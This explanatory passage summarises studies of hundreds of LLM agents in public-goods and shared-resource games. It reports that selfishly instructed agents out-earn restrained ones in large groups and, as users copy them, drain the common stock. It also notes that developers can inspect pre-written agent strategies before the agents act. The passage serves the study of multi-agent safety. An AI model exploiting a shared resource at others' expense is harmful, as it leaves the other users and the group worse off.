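In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked how a large population would behave if people chose an assistant, gave it a general instruction and let it act alone. They tested the newest models in this research, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, each a company's smaller and less expensive model. Each model received a description of a game and an instruction to be either collective or selfish. It wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a short computer program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, and played them against one another.

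One of their three games is nearly the same as the five users' lake. A restrained agent takes half of an equal share of the stock, and an intensive one takes the full share. With five agents and 100 tons, a restrained agent takes 10 tons and an intensive one takes 20. If every agent takes its full share, the stock is permanently exhausted.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copy one another. After each set of four games, a user compares earnings with another user chosen at random and is more likely to adopt that user's model and instruction if the other earned more. They repeated this for 2,000 generations. Welfare in the table runs from 0, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100 percent, the highest.

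| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 4 | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of four, chance sometimes brings together four restrained agents. They do very well and other users copy them, which protects the resource. Nearly every group of 64 contains both selfish and restrained agents. The selfish agents earn more than the restrained ones in the same group, so other users copy the users who have selfish agents, and this ruins the resource. The exact outcome depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but larger groups remained at greater risk.

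These agents could not talk to, fine or recognise one another, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do, but they did not test any of these.

Language-model agents can fail because of poor coordination as well as selfishness. Poor coordination was the main problem in *Worse Together*, and fining overuse does not settle who should take what.

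Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that models' behaviour in games predicts their behaviour at work, though the question remains partly open. They had teams of agents analyse scientific data and write reports under a shared budget. Models that put in more effort in a game where the group's result depends on the member who contributes least also wrote more accurate reports, even after accounting for general ability. An operator could therefore use inexpensive games to screen models before putting them in charge of a shared budget.

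Willis and colleagues' method adds a safeguard that fishing villages don't have. Each strategy is a program written in advance, so a developer can read it, test it against thousands of possible situations and reject it before the agent takes anything from the shared resource. This works only as long as the agent follows the program. When agents decide afresh each round, as in the other experiments, developers have nothing to inspect beforehand.
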